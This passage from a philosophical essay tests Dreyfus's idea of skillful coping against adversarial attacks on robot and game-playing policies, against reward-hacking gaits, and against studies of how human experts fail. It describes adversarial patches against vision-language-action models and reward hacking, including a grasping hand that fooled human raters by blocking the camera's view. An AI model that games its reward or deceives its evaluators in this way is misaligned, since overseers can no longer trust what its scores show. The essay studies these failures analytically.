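In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) offer an explanation of why some patches work across many tasks. They compared the network's internal response to each part of the image with its usual response to the robot's arm. Some patches produced a strong arm-like response, as if there were a second robot where the patch was. Others weakened the response to the real arm. In both cases, the policy had poor information about where the robot's body was.

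To test this idea, they added a picture of a second robot arm to the camera image. OpenVLA's success rates on the four sets of LIBERO tasks fell from between 53% and 78% to between 1% and 7%. OpenVLA receives only the image and the instruction, so it couldn't check the picture against joint readings. π0 also receives joint readings and did better, but its success rates still fell from between 85% and 95% to between 25% and 61%.

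A person reaching for a cup usually knows where their hand is without looking, and another person's hand on the table doesn't confuse them. These policies evidently rely on seeing the arm, even when more reliable information about its position is available. This is fairly strong evidence that they lack the bodily skill Merleau-Ponty described, in which the body is not just another object in view.

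The missing check is easy to add, however, and Wang, Xu and Li did so without any retraining. They used the joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, and compared this with where the network's response placed it. If the two disagreed, their system hid the suspicious part of the image from the policy. A real arm running OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defense.

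The defense can't stop a patch that changes the policy's perception of the cup but not of the arm. Even without the defense, some policies are less vulnerable than others. Two attack methods that reduced OpenVLA's success rate to almost zero left π0's between 53% and 97%.

### Adversarial policies in games

An adversary can also be an opponent that follows the rules. In 2019, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents for simulated humanoids that wrestled or tried to run past each other. Some of these opponents won by lying on the ground and moving their limbs in odd ways, which made the other humanoid fall over without being touched. That humanoid did much better when the researchers hid the opponent's position from it, so the strange movements were disrupting its policy. Training it against one such opponent protected it from that opponent but not from newly trained ones.

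In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues did something similar in the board game Go. Their adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, although weak amateurs could beat the adversary. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a threat that human players would normally notice. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games with it, without a computer's help during play.

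In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses, including repeated rounds of training against adversaries. Some stopped the original attack, but new adversaries beat all three. A defense that stops known attacks may therefore still fail against new ones, even in a game with simple rules and unlimited practice.

KataGo is still extraordinarily good at Go, and a definition of skill at Go that excluded it because of this trick would be hard to take seriously. But the trick is evidence against the more specific claim that KataGo understands surrounded groups of stones the way human players do. People had no reason to doubt this from its games against strong players, because those games hardly ever produced the relevant positions.

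### Does a bad worst case count against coping?

A system can perform excellently on average and still do badly in the worst case, as the humanoid and KataGo both show. Dreyfus's examples of skill concern the average case, or something close to it. His tennis player has a feel for the situations that tennis produces, and Dreyfus describes the expert's swing when it is going well. His account allows that some series of bounces and gusts could defeat the player.

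The mere existence of a successful attack is therefore not strong evidence against coping. If a thorough search within generous limits would defeat almost any agent, then P(B | C), the probability of such a failure given coping, is close to 1, and so is the likelihood ratio.

The details of the failure can be more informative. Any walker has to respond to a push and can withstand only so much force, but a square patterned patch under a bowl is irrelevant to lifting the bowl. A failure caused by the patch suggests that the policy is responding to image features that don't matter to the task, which is what Dreyfus's similarity argument would lead us to expect. The likelihood ratio should therefore be higher for the patches than for the pushes.

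False orientation readings fall somewhere in between. Orientation matters for walking, and a robot given false readings is acting partly on wrong information. But ANYmal also had joint readings, and the retrained policy stayed upright with larger errors, so a controller could do better with the same sensors. The failures are therefore fair evidence of a weakness in the original policy, though one that rarely showed in the field.

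### The unequal-access objection

A defender of the robots can object that these searches have no human equivalent. The adversary was trained on an exact copy of ANYmal's policy and could start again after every fall. Nobody can copy a gymnast or return her to exactly the same state for a million trials, so we don't know whether seven well-timed nudges would reliably topple her. Without some estimate of P(B | C), we can't say how strongly the robot's failure counts against skillful coping.

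Shi and colleagues' volunteers give a rough idea of what a search on a more human scale would find. They knew about robots, could see the robot, and had five minutes each, but ninety-seven of them failed, even against the simple policy. If we could test robots only as thoroughly as we can test people, we would probably have called this one robust.

Critics can reply that some attacks need very little access to the controller. Liu and colleagues' patch disrupted four policies that were not used to design it. Yang and colleagues' ball required only the models' outputs, and the second arm in the image needed no optimization. They can add that some attacks look trivial to people, since no one would expect a patterned mat to stop a competent adult from picking up a bowl.

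The point about access is weaker than it looks. The search for the ball's pattern took about a week of computing, and Liu and colleagues had full access to FastWAM, though none to the other four. An attack that carries over to similar systems also has a human counterpart, since a visual illusion that fools a few people usually fools most others.

The point about triviality is stronger because it depends only on whether the disturbance should matter to someone doing the task, not on how anyone found it. The random pattern and the second arm are the best evidence here. Neither required a search for the policy's weaknesses, which makes them more like the moved camera than like the adversary's pushes, so the objection about unequal access hardly applies to them.

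The search works partly because the policy stays the same from one attempt to the next, an advantage of unequal access that critics can count against the robot. A gymnast who fell twice in the same way would begin to expect the third push, so her weaknesses would change during the search. Dreyfus would attribute this to the intentional arc, through which her earlier falls change how the next push looks to her. ANYmal's policy made no such adjustment until engineers retrained it. The robot's falls then changed how it responded to later disturbances, much as a weak backhand improves with practice against a tennis partner who keeps hitting to it.

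## What do gaits that exploit the reward show?

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can go wrong even if nobody disturbs it, because training is a search for whatever earns the most reward. If some strange way of moving earns more reward than walking, training may well find it. The robot has then succeeded at something its designers didn't want, which raises the question of whether it has a skill.

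### How a walking reward works

There is no formula for good walking, so engineers score it with a weighted sum of quantities they can measure. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) used nine such terms to train ANYmal. Two reward the robot for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. Six subtract points for problems such as bouncing, rocking, high motor torque and collisions. The last rewards the time each foot spends in the air, which encourages longer steps.

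None of the nine reward terms defines walking. Training always produced a trot, but the robot often dragged a leg or held its body unreasonably high or low until Rudin and colleagues adjusted the weights. To get a two-legged robot to walk, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot.

A small example shows how the weights can favor the wrong gait. Suppose we command a robot to move at 0.5 meters per second and reward it at each step with

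r = exp(−(v − 0.5)² / 0.25) − w·E

where v is its speed, E is its effort and w is the weight on effort. The first term has the same form as the speed term for ANYmal. It equals 1 at exactly the right speed and falls toward 0 as the error grows. The speeds and efforts below are invented.

| Gait | Speed (m/s) | Speed term | Effort | Reward, w = 0.01 | Reward, w = 0.1 | Reward, w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
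| Walking | 0.5 | 1.00 | 4 | **0.96** | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Dragging a leg | 0.4 | 0.96 | 3 | 0.93 | **0.66** | 0.21 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | **0.37** |

Each gait scores highest at one of the three weights. With w = 0.1, adding a bonus of 0.1 for lifting all four feet would raise walking to 0.70, above dragging, which would stay at 0.66. But a robot that hopped would also earn the bonus.

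Dragging a leg does so well because the speed term is nearly flat around its peak. A robot that is 20% too slow loses only 4% of the term. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, shows why this matters for a robot that should stand still. Suppose drifting forward at speed v makes balancing slightly easier, and that this is worth b·v in reward. For small v, the total is about

1 − 4v² + b·v

which is highest at v = b/8. Drifting therefore beats standing still however small b is, as long as it is positive. Subtracting a further λ·v solves the problem if λ is larger than b. Bora's simulated humanoid crept forward whenever it should have stood still, and a cost of this kind reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 meters per second.

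### Falling, hovering and rocking in place

The best-known early cases come from simulated evolution, which keeps the highest-scoring designs in each generation and varies them to make the next. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects firsthand accounts of such experiments. In one from 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

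When Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping, he first scored creatures by the greatest height their center of gravity reached, and some evolved into towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground. This produced a creature shaped like a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot up as it toppled and scored almost ten times as well as the real jumpers.

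Reinforcement learning still produces similar behavior. *Dynamics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Agile and Energy-Efficient Locomotion* (2026) describes a hopping robot with rotors that was supposed to reach a target height on each hop. Under a strict penalty for height errors, it hovered at that height with its leg extended and never touched the ground. In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025), a robot meant to roll either rocked in place or made twisting, frog-like hops, depending on which reward term dominated. It rolled properly only after the engineers locked some of its joints so that its legs formed a kind of wheel.

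Many reward terms are meant to prevent this sort of behavior. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) includes one because a robot could otherwise stand still and earn the full reward for keeping its feet in place, not slipping and moving smoothly. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes penalties that engineers added after earlier versions of a four-legged robot scraped their calves along the ground or pushed joints to their limits.

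One well-known robot that moved without using its feet is less clearly an exploit. In the experiment behind *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014), a computer searched for the fastest gait of a simulated six-legged robot for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground all the time, but the search found one in which the robot lay on its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a valid solution because it met the request exactly.

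*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result with a two-legged walker. Researchers removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the torso drops too low, and ran a search that rewarded new ways of moving. The walker immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. The paper lists this as exploiting a weakness in the environment, but the researchers had removed the rule on purpose to see what would happen, and they had asked for gaits across the full range of foot contact.

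In another of their cases, from 2017, a simulated robot hand was learning to grasp objects. Its reward came from people who watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked closer to success. They saw the scene from only one angle, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

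We can't tell from these accounts how common such behavior is. Lehman and colleagues selected 32 stories from 90 submissions, and Dharna and colleagues selected 26. Both groups looked for surprises, and neither counted the training runs that produced an ordinary gait. Published robot studies have the opposite bias, because engineers usually correct a bad reward before they report their results.

### Which gaits survive on a real robot?

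All the gaits so far would earn a high score even in a perfect simulator, but others depend on errors in the simulator. Some of the swimmers that Sims evolved shot through the water by rapidly twitching small body parts. His program calculated motion in short time steps with Euler's method, which assumes that velocity and force stay constant during each step. This is accurate enough for slow movements, but it can give fast ones energy that has no physical source.

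A part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring shows how. Under the simplest version of Euler's method, each step multiplies its energy by

1 + (ωh)²

where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the part swings. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a slow swing with ω = 1 gains 0.01% per step. A swing ten times as fast gains 1%, which multiplies its energy by about 2.7 in a single second.

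Some simulated soft robots exploited a different error. Their simulator used longer time steps for bodies made of fewer cells, so evolution reduced each robot to a few cells. The lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

Only some of these behaviors could occur outside the simulator. A tall creature would fall over in the real world too, and a robot with powerful enough rotors could hover. But no real floor would push a robot along because its feet had sunk into it. A gait that depends on such an error is extremely brittle, since it would fail in any world with the correct physics.

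Direct evidence from hardware is limited, because engineers have little reason to put an obviously broken gait on an expensive robot. The closest test is in *DrEureka*, where Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write rewards for a small four-legged robot. They note that policies can often score higher in simulation by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally. A policy trained on a reward without safety terms did not move forward at all on the real robot. With safety terms, the robot averaged 1.21 meters per second, and adding domain randomization raised this to 1.66. The first policy may have failed because it relied on errors in the simulator or because it demanded more than the motors could deliver, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

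Unusual gaits can also work well on real robots. Cully and colleagues stored about 13,000 gaits from simulation and let a real six-legged robot try the promising ones. The robot usually found a good gait in about three trials, and the gaits it chose were typically about 30% faster than a standard hand-designed one. When the robot was missing a leg, the standard gait moved it at about 0.04 meters per second, while a gait it found reached 0.21.

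A gait that looks wrong to us can be more robust than the one we had in mind. Lehman and colleagues recount how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers directly on small wheeled robots, without a simulator. The robots had to reach a light, and many spun their way toward it instead of steering smoothly. Spinning looked inefficient, but it worked at higher speeds than the textbook method, tolerated differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners.

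### When other measures go wrong

Bora argues that the reward is only one of several stand-ins for what engineers want, and that the others can mislead them in the same way. His evidence comes from a single training run of 13,500 rounds with a humanoid robot, done only in simulation, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

One problem did come from the reward. For training on rough ground, Bora removed a penalty on twisting the waist, which he had inherited from a different robot. The waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit throughout. The robot fell in 2.8% of trials with this problem and 5.3% after he corrected it, so someone judging by falls alone would have preferred the twisted version.

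The next problem was the test that decided when to make training harder. The robot was learning to lift one leg, and the program raised the target height whenever the average error, over ten joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians. The robot passed every check with both feet on the ground. The hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, or about 1.03 radians, but it was one joint in ten and was wrong for only about 30% of the movement, so it added 1.03 × 0.3 / 10 ≈ 0.03 radians to the average. To fail the test by itself, the hip would have had to miss by more than a full turn.

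The movement that Bora had told the robot to copy was partly at fault. It put the robot's center of mass 21 centimeters to the side of the standing foot, so no robot with that body could have held the pose. He tried seven changes to the reward and the training, but none helped. The robot did better when he redesigned the movement with a lean of about 20 degrees and fed it directly to the motors, leaving the policy to make corrections. When the policy had to find the lean from the reward alone, the robot leaned by only 1 to 3 degrees. People shift their weight over the standing leg without thinking, so the small lean is some evidence that the policy lacked a basic part of balancing.

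The last problem, which applies to robustness tests in general, is that a controller can appear brittle or skillful because of how someone tests it. In one of Bora's tests, a gentle push of 0.5 meters per second from one side toppled 88% of the robots, while a push four times as strong toppled only 50%. He had started all the simulated robots at the same moment, so each push reached every robot at the same point in its stride. After he varied the timing, the gentle push toppled 3% of walking robots and the strong one 47%. Adding more robots to the original test would have made its results more precise without correcting this error.

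### Skilled at a task nobody wanted?

On one reading of these cases, the designer made the mistake, while the policy adapted closely to the world it was trained in and became good at the task its reward actually describes.

This fits some cases well. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that learned to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. It circled in a lagoon without ever finishing the race, timing its turns to hit three targets just as they reappeared, and scored 20% more than human players on average. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let them push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground. This was a flaw in the physics, but it was part of the only world the seekers had, and they used it at the right moment.

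Other cases don't fit the idea of skillful coping well. A tower that falls over isn't responding to anything, and a robot that jams its waist against the joint's limit isn't showing skill. A policy can earn high reward with almost no responsiveness if the score is easy to get. We could find out which kind of case we have by changing the conditions and seeing whether the policy still gets its reward. For example, we could change how quickly the targets in the lagoon reappear and see whether the boat adjusts its circle. The case reports rarely include such a test.

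### Who decides what counts as success?

Dreyfus suggests a less favorable reading. He points out that success in reinforcement learning is "defined by the researcher", whereas for an agent in the world it depends on the agent's own satisfaction. This satisfaction is the last of his three bodily constraints on generalization. On this reading, a hovering robot would show that the goal was not its own.

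But if the researcher's definition of success rules out coping, it does so for every robot trained this way, including one that walks well, and the exploit only illustrates the argument. An agent with its own satisfactions might also be more likely to exploit a reward. Suppose someone gives a dog a treat each time it brings back a ball, and because the dog likes treats, it learns to drop the ball a step away and pick it up again. Nobody would conclude from this that the dog can't fetch or that nothing matters to it.

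A better version of the argument looks at what guides the robot while it moves. During training, ANYmal had a second network, called a critic, that predicted how much reward was still to come. This was a little like the sense of better and worse that Dreyfus attributes to his tennis player. On the real robot, Rudin and colleagues ran only the finished policy, which received sensor readings and commands but no reward. The policy might still carry some trace of that sense in the way it corrects a stumble. We would have to examine those corrections to find out, because a high score would not show it.

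The hand that only appeared to grasp is the clearest case for Dreyfus. Maximal grip draws a person's hand toward a more secure hold, whereas training drew this hand toward a position that looked secure to someone watching a screen. The camera's position mattered more than contact with the object, even though contact is what a skilled hand would be sensitive to. Still, the fault was in what the hand had learned rather than in the training method, which no longer rewarded the illusion once the viewers could judge depth.

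### Athletes who exploit the rules

In 1968, Dick Fosbury won the Olympic high jump by going over the bar backward and head first, when most of his rivals crossed it face down. The rules required him to take off from one foot and leave the bar in place, but not to use any particular style. By arching his back, a jumper can clear the bar while his center of mass passes beneath it. Fosbury developed the technique gradually as a teenager, largely by experimenting in competition.

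Fosbury's success counts against the view that exploiting a measure is incompatible with skill. It also weakens the objection that success was defined from outside, because officials wrote the rules of the high jump long before he took it up. Skilled agents evidently exploit measures of success, so P(B | C), the probability of such behavior given coping, is not small.

Critics can reply that the Fosbury flop wasn't an exploit, because the point of the event is to get over a high bar and Fosbury got over it. His jump is more like the elbow-walking robot than the hovering one. But sport has closer parallels. In the 1970s, a few long jumpers turned a somersault in the air, and officials banned the technique as dangerous, much as engineers add a penalty to a reward. At the 2012 Olympics, officials disqualified four badminton pairs for trying to lose matches in order to get easier opponents in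 the next round. These players were among the best in the world, and they played badly because the tournament's rules rewarded it.

The badminton players could also have played properly. They knew the difference between winning a match and improving their position in the tournament, and they could tell from the booing that the crowd disapproved of their choice. Nothing in the hovering robot's training distinguished a good hop from a good score. This difference between the robot and the players has more to do with understanding what an activity is for than with bodily skill. Dreyfus's tennis player doesn't think about the purpose of tennis during a swing. A more useful test of whether a robot has that kind of skill would be to train it on a reward that matches what we want, then push it off balance and watch how it recovers.

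## How do human experts fail?

A robot's failure counts against skillful coping only if skilled people would be less likely to fail in the same way, so we need to know how skilled people fail. Psychologists have studied basketball players, chess masters and golfers, as well as ordinary adults, who are highly practiced at walking, reaching and seeing. Most of these studies were designed to answer other questions, but they give a rough picture of what practiced skill can withstand.

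### A special place on the basketball court

A free throw in basketball is an unopposed shot from a line 15 feet from the basket. Experienced players have taken thousands of them, usually as set shots, with both feet on the floor. They rarely practice set shots from anywhere else. *Especial Skills* (Keetch, 2009) reports experiments on whether this practice improves set shots in general or only those from the line.

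Eight men from a leading US college team each took 50 set shots from each of seven distances between 9 and 21 feet. Accuracy generally fell with distance. To predict each player's accuracy at 15 feet, the researchers fitted a straight line to his results from the other six distances. The average prediction was 72%, but the players made 80.8% of their shots from 15 feet.

Eight women from a Canadian university team showed a similar advantage. They scored 74.9% from the free-throw line, against a predicted 68.4%, on a scale that gave some credit for near misses. The advantage did not appear in recreational players, or in the university players when they took jump shots, which players practice from all over the court. Skilled players also did better from the line than from other spots 15 feet away at an angle to the basket. *An especial skill in elite wheelchair basketball players* reports the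 same free-throw advantage in twelve elite players.

The advantage could depend on the markings on the floor. Keetch and her colleagues covered the floor with a tarp, and the women did just as well. But Stöckel and Breslin (2013), in *The Influence of Visual Contextual Information*, left the markings visible and made them misleading. Without telling the players, they moved the basket 30 centimeters toward the free-throw line for one group of twelve semi-professionals and 30 centimeters away from it for another twelve. The table shows each group's success from the usual free-throw distance.

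| Basket | Actual success | Predicted from nearby distances |
|---|---|---|
| Usual place | 70.8% | 58.8% |
| 30 cm closer to the line | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| 30 cm farther from the line | 66.4% | 68.4% |

The players who faced a moved basket had no special advantage at the distance they had practiced for years. Instead, their advantage was at the painted line, where they did an average of 4.5 percentage points better than predicted, even though the line was now at the wrong distance. Stöckel and Breslin suggest that players rely on the line when they can see it and on the basket when they can't. If so, experts can cope better with losing a familiar cue than with being misled by one.

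Most people would expect a semi-professional to cope with a shift of 30 centimeters. The players did cope in one sense, since their overall accuracy did not differ reliably from that of the players whose basket had not moved. They lost an extra advantage at one spot but kept their general ability to shoot.

Varied practice seems to make such special advantages less likely. Czyż and Moss (2016), in *Specificity vs. Generalizability*, tested archers who regularly train at four distances. Ten men shot 30 arrows from each of 20 distances, and 70 meters was the only distance where they did reliably better than their results at untrained distances predicted. Eight women showed no advantage at any of their four distances. *Especial skills in experienced archers* (2018) did find an advantage at the distance each archer had practiced most, so the effect may depend on how unevenly people practice.

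Keetch also noticed that skilled players did worst on their first shot after moving to a new distance and improved sharply on the second. Professional games show a similar pattern. Over two seasons in the early 1980s, the Boston Celtics made 70.6% of their first free throws and 75.2% of their second. Experts seem to use the result of one attempt to adjust the next, even on a shot they know extremely well.

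### Chess masters and familiar patterns

Dreyfus often used chess as an example of expertise, although it is not a bodily skill, and researchers can change a chess position more precisely than a tennis rally. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a strong club player and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, the master correctly placed about 16 of some 25 pieces, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

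Chase and Simon concluded that chess masters don't have unusually good short-term memories. They remember familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, which a random arrangement breaks up. However, Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, later combined studies from several fields and found a moderate correlation between expertise and memory for random material. They explain this by the few small chunks that still occur by chance.

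Remembering a position is different from playing it well, so a more direct test is to give players positions from openings they don't normally play. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes a study in which specialists were about one standard deviation worse at both remembering such positions and solving problems. A grandmaster would then perform like a master, which is a substantial loss but still far better than most players.

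Familiar patterns can also keep experts from seeing better solutions. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave chess players a position with two forced wins. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that young players commonly learn. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Bilalić and colleagues then moved one piece to rule out the smothered mate and showed the new position to the experts who had missed the shorter win and to a group of weaker players.

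| Players | Found the three-move win, both wins possible | Found it, smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 100% | not needed |
| 6 international masters | 50% | 100% |
| 11 masters | 18% | 100% |
| 11 candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| 8 class A club players | not shown | 63% |
| 8 class B club players | not shown | 13% |
| 8 class C club players | not shown | 0% |

All the masters could find the three-move win, but most missed it when the familiar win was also available. With that distraction, they did about as well as class B players did without it, and the candidate masters did no better than class C players, whose skill is about average for rated players. This is a loss of roughly three standard deviations. Twelve other experts who saw both solutions greatly underestimated this loss, predicting on average that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find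 the shorter one.

The players all noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter, and those who failed looked for about as long as those who succeeded. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that experts' eyes keep returning to the parts of the board that matter for their first idea, even while they believe they are looking for alternatives. In Dreyfus's intentional arc, past experience changes what a situation seems to call for, and here it made a worse answer stand out.

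The mistake would not have changed the result of a real game, because both sequences win. Experts do much better when the familiar move is harmful. Sheridan and Reingold (2013) found in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* that every expert avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder, and that their attention gradually moved away from it.

Some changes create a different task. Bilalić and colleagues discuss a study in which bridge players faced a computer under altered rules. The experts still beat the novices but had more trouble than the novices adapting to deep changes in how the game worked. Bilalić and colleagues reply that nobody is an expert at a game with new rules. That reply does not cover the masters who missed the shorter win, since they were playing ordinary chess.

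### Stopped escalators and prism goggles

People who step onto a stopped escalator often feel a lurch, even though they can see it isn't moving. *The broken escalator phenomenon* (Reynolds and Bronstein, 2003) reproduced this with a motorized sled. Fourteen healthy adults walked onto the sled 10 times while it was still and 20 times while it moved at 1.2 meters per second. The experimenters then told them clearly that it would not move again, and the participants walked onto it 10 more times.

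| | Walking speed before stepping on | Forward sway |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sled had moved | 0.60 m/s | 1.8 cm |
| First walk after the warning | 0.71 m/s | 11.4 cm |
| Second walk after the warning | 0.63 m/s | close to normal |

While the sled was moving, the participants had learned to approach it at about 0.90 meters per second. On the first walk after the warning, they still approached too fast, and all of them swayed forward at least a little. Most were surprised, although they later confirmed that they had understood and believed the warning. In another test, the sled stopped without any specific warning, and the average sway was 8.6 centimeters, which was not reliably different from the sway after a clear warning.

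This result gives some support to Dreyfus's view that beliefs don't direct absorbed movement. The participants knew that the sled was stationary, but this knowledge brought them only about two-thirds of the way back to their normal speed and did not prevent the sway. The result also causes trouble for Dreyfus, because it shows that absorbed movement can respond to a past situation instead of the present one. The error lasted for about one step onto the sled, though one calf muscle remained more active than normal on the second walk.

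Prism goggles disturb a skill for longer. They shift everything the wearer sees to one side, rather like moving a robot's camera. According to Reynolds and Bronstein, people usually miss when they first reach for a target, soon regain their accuracy, and then miss in the opposite direction when they take the goggles off. This last error, called an aftereffect, shows that the wearers had changed how they reach rather than merely learning to aim off to one side.

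In 1996, the neuroscientist Thomas Thach and his colleagues measured this in people throwing balls of clay at a target. Their healthy volunteers typically adapted within 10 to 30 throws. The adaptation did not carry over to the other hand, and for some people it did not even carry over from overhand to underhand throws with the same hand. After weeks of practice both with and without the prisms, however, people had learned two ways of throwing and could switch between them, throwing accurately from the first attempt.

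An adult who puts on prism goggles fails a moved-camera test at first. Their throwing, after a lifetime of practice, would look brittle if the test allowed only one throw and robust if it allowed 30.

### Misleading sights

Vision can also upset balance. Lee and Aronson (1974), in *Visual proprioceptive control of standing in human infants*, built a room with three walls and a ceiling but no floor. It hung from ropes, so they could swing it silently past someone standing on solid ground. When the wall ahead moves away, the view resembles what a person would see while swaying backward. Someone who relies on vision for balance will lean forward to compensate.

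Lee and Aronson tested seven infants aged 13 to 16 months, who had been walking for 1 to 22 weeks. In 82% of trials, the infants swayed, staggered or fell in the direction the room had moved. They fell in 33%. Three of the infants became so distressed that the experimenters stopped early.

The falls are better evidence about beginners than about experts, because the infants had only just learned to walk. Adults in the same room also tended to sway with the walls, but less. Lee and Aronson attribute this to practice, which they say improves the sense of balance that comes from the joints, muscles and soles of the feet, and so makes people less dependent on vision. Wann, Mon-Williams and Rushton (1998), in *Postural control and co-ordination disorders*, repeated the experiment with several age groups and found that children of 3 and 4 still rely heavily on vision. Part of expertise in standing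 seems to be having another source of information when one is wrong.

In sport, opponents try to mislead each other. A rugby player may lean one way before running the other, and a basketball player may look away from the teammate they are about to pass to. Wilfried Kunde and colleagues showed in 2011 that people take longer to judge the direction of a basketball pass when the passer looks the wrong way. Experience can help. In 2006, Robin Jackson and colleagues showed rugby players video clips of opponents who were about to change direction, and the highly skilled players were fooled less easily than the less skilled ones. Feints still work in elite sport, and a defender who waits to see whether a move is a feint may be too late to stop a real one.

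An adversarial image contains small changes calculated to make a computer misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed such images to fool a range of computer models, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The changes influenced what people reported seeing.

People given longer to look can usually identify the objects correctly, but the effect does not disappear completely. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of subtly altered pictures with no time limit and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered toward "cat" more often than chance would predict, even when neither picture showed a cat. This is a slight bias in a forced choice, and it would not make people mistake another object for a cat.

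### Choking and the yips

Skilled people can also fail when only the importance of the task has changed. Choking means performing worse under pressure than one is able to. DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) distinguish choking from simply performing badly, since a weak golfer who misses a putt in a tournament may be playing at their usual level.

Experts can perform considerably worse under pressure. Air & Space Magazine's *The Science of Choking Under Pressure* describes a laboratory test in which the psychologist Sian Beilock offered expert golfers money for good putting and brought in an audience. The golfers were about 20% less accurate on putts of three to five feet. The pressure made these easy shots uncertain, but the golfers had not lost the ability to putt.

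There are two main explanations for why experts fail under pressure. According to self-focus theories, pressure makes people attend to their movements and try to control them, which interferes with normally automatic processes. According to distraction theories, pressure makes people worry, which leaves too little attention for the task.

In 2001, Beilock and Thomas Carr tested these explanations by training 54 novices to putt, Scientific American reported. One group practiced normally, another practiced while doing a distracting second task, and a third practiced on camera after hearing that a golf professional would assess them. The group that practiced on camera held up best under pressure, which suggests that they had become used to paying attention to themselves. If distraction caused choking, the group that practiced with a second task should have done best. But the participants were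 novices who had trained only briefly, so the result may not apply to people with years of experience.

DeCaro and colleagues argue that both explanations can be right. In their experiments, rewards for good results mostly harmed performance on tasks that depend on holding information in mind, while being watched mostly harmed performance on tasks that people learn without being able to state a rule. A tournament golfer faces both kinds of pressure at once.

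The yips are a more lasting breakdown, in which an athlete loses control of a familiar movement. In *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain quote a cricket bowler who said, "I've never experienced anything so terrifying". Some cases may be partly neurological. In 2003, researchers at the Mayo Clinic proposed that golfers' yips range from choking to focal dystonia, a disorder that causes involuntary muscle contractions during particular movements.

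Dreyfus's favorite example was Chuck Knoblauch, an award-winning second baseman who joined the New York Yankees in 1998 and began to have trouble with the short throw to first base. One throw hit a spectator in the face. Dreyfus noted that Knoblauch could still play brilliantly when he had no time to think, and concluded that Knoblauch had begun to think about how he was throwing.

### Does attention disrupt expert skill?

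Dreyfus concluded from such cases that experts who step back to monitor what they are doing lose the absorption that made them experts and perform at best like someone who is merely competent. He and his brother Stuart also described an informal experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at about five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, so the brothers concluded that he did not need deliberate analysis to play well.

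Controlled experiments support part of this view. In 2002, Beilock and colleagues reported that experienced golfers putted more accurately while doing a distracting task than while attending to each step of the stroke. Experienced soccer players dribbling around obstacles showed the same pattern, but only with their stronger foot. With their weaker foot, they did better when they attended to the movement, as novices did with either foot. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, Flegal and Anderson found that even describing a putt in detail afterward made the more skilled golfers in their study perform worse when they tried the putt again.

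The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former professional ballet dancer, argues in her 2016 book *Thought in Action* that experts often think about what they are doing and benefit from it. She objects that the experiments in which attention disrupts expert performance direct it to things experts would not normally monitor, such as which side of the foot last touched the ball. The disruption may occur because this way of paying attention is unfamiliar, so the experiments provide little evidence about the kinds of attention that experts have practiced.

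Christensen and colleagues agree that attention to the parts of a movement can disrupt it, but they don't think this shows that expert skill is automatic. They think experts can quickly shift their attention between strategy and the details of a movement, and make small adjustments to either. They argue that athletes need this control because opponents, weather, injuries and crowds keep creating conditions they haven't met before. Many elite athletes train outside their comfort zone to prepare for such conditions.

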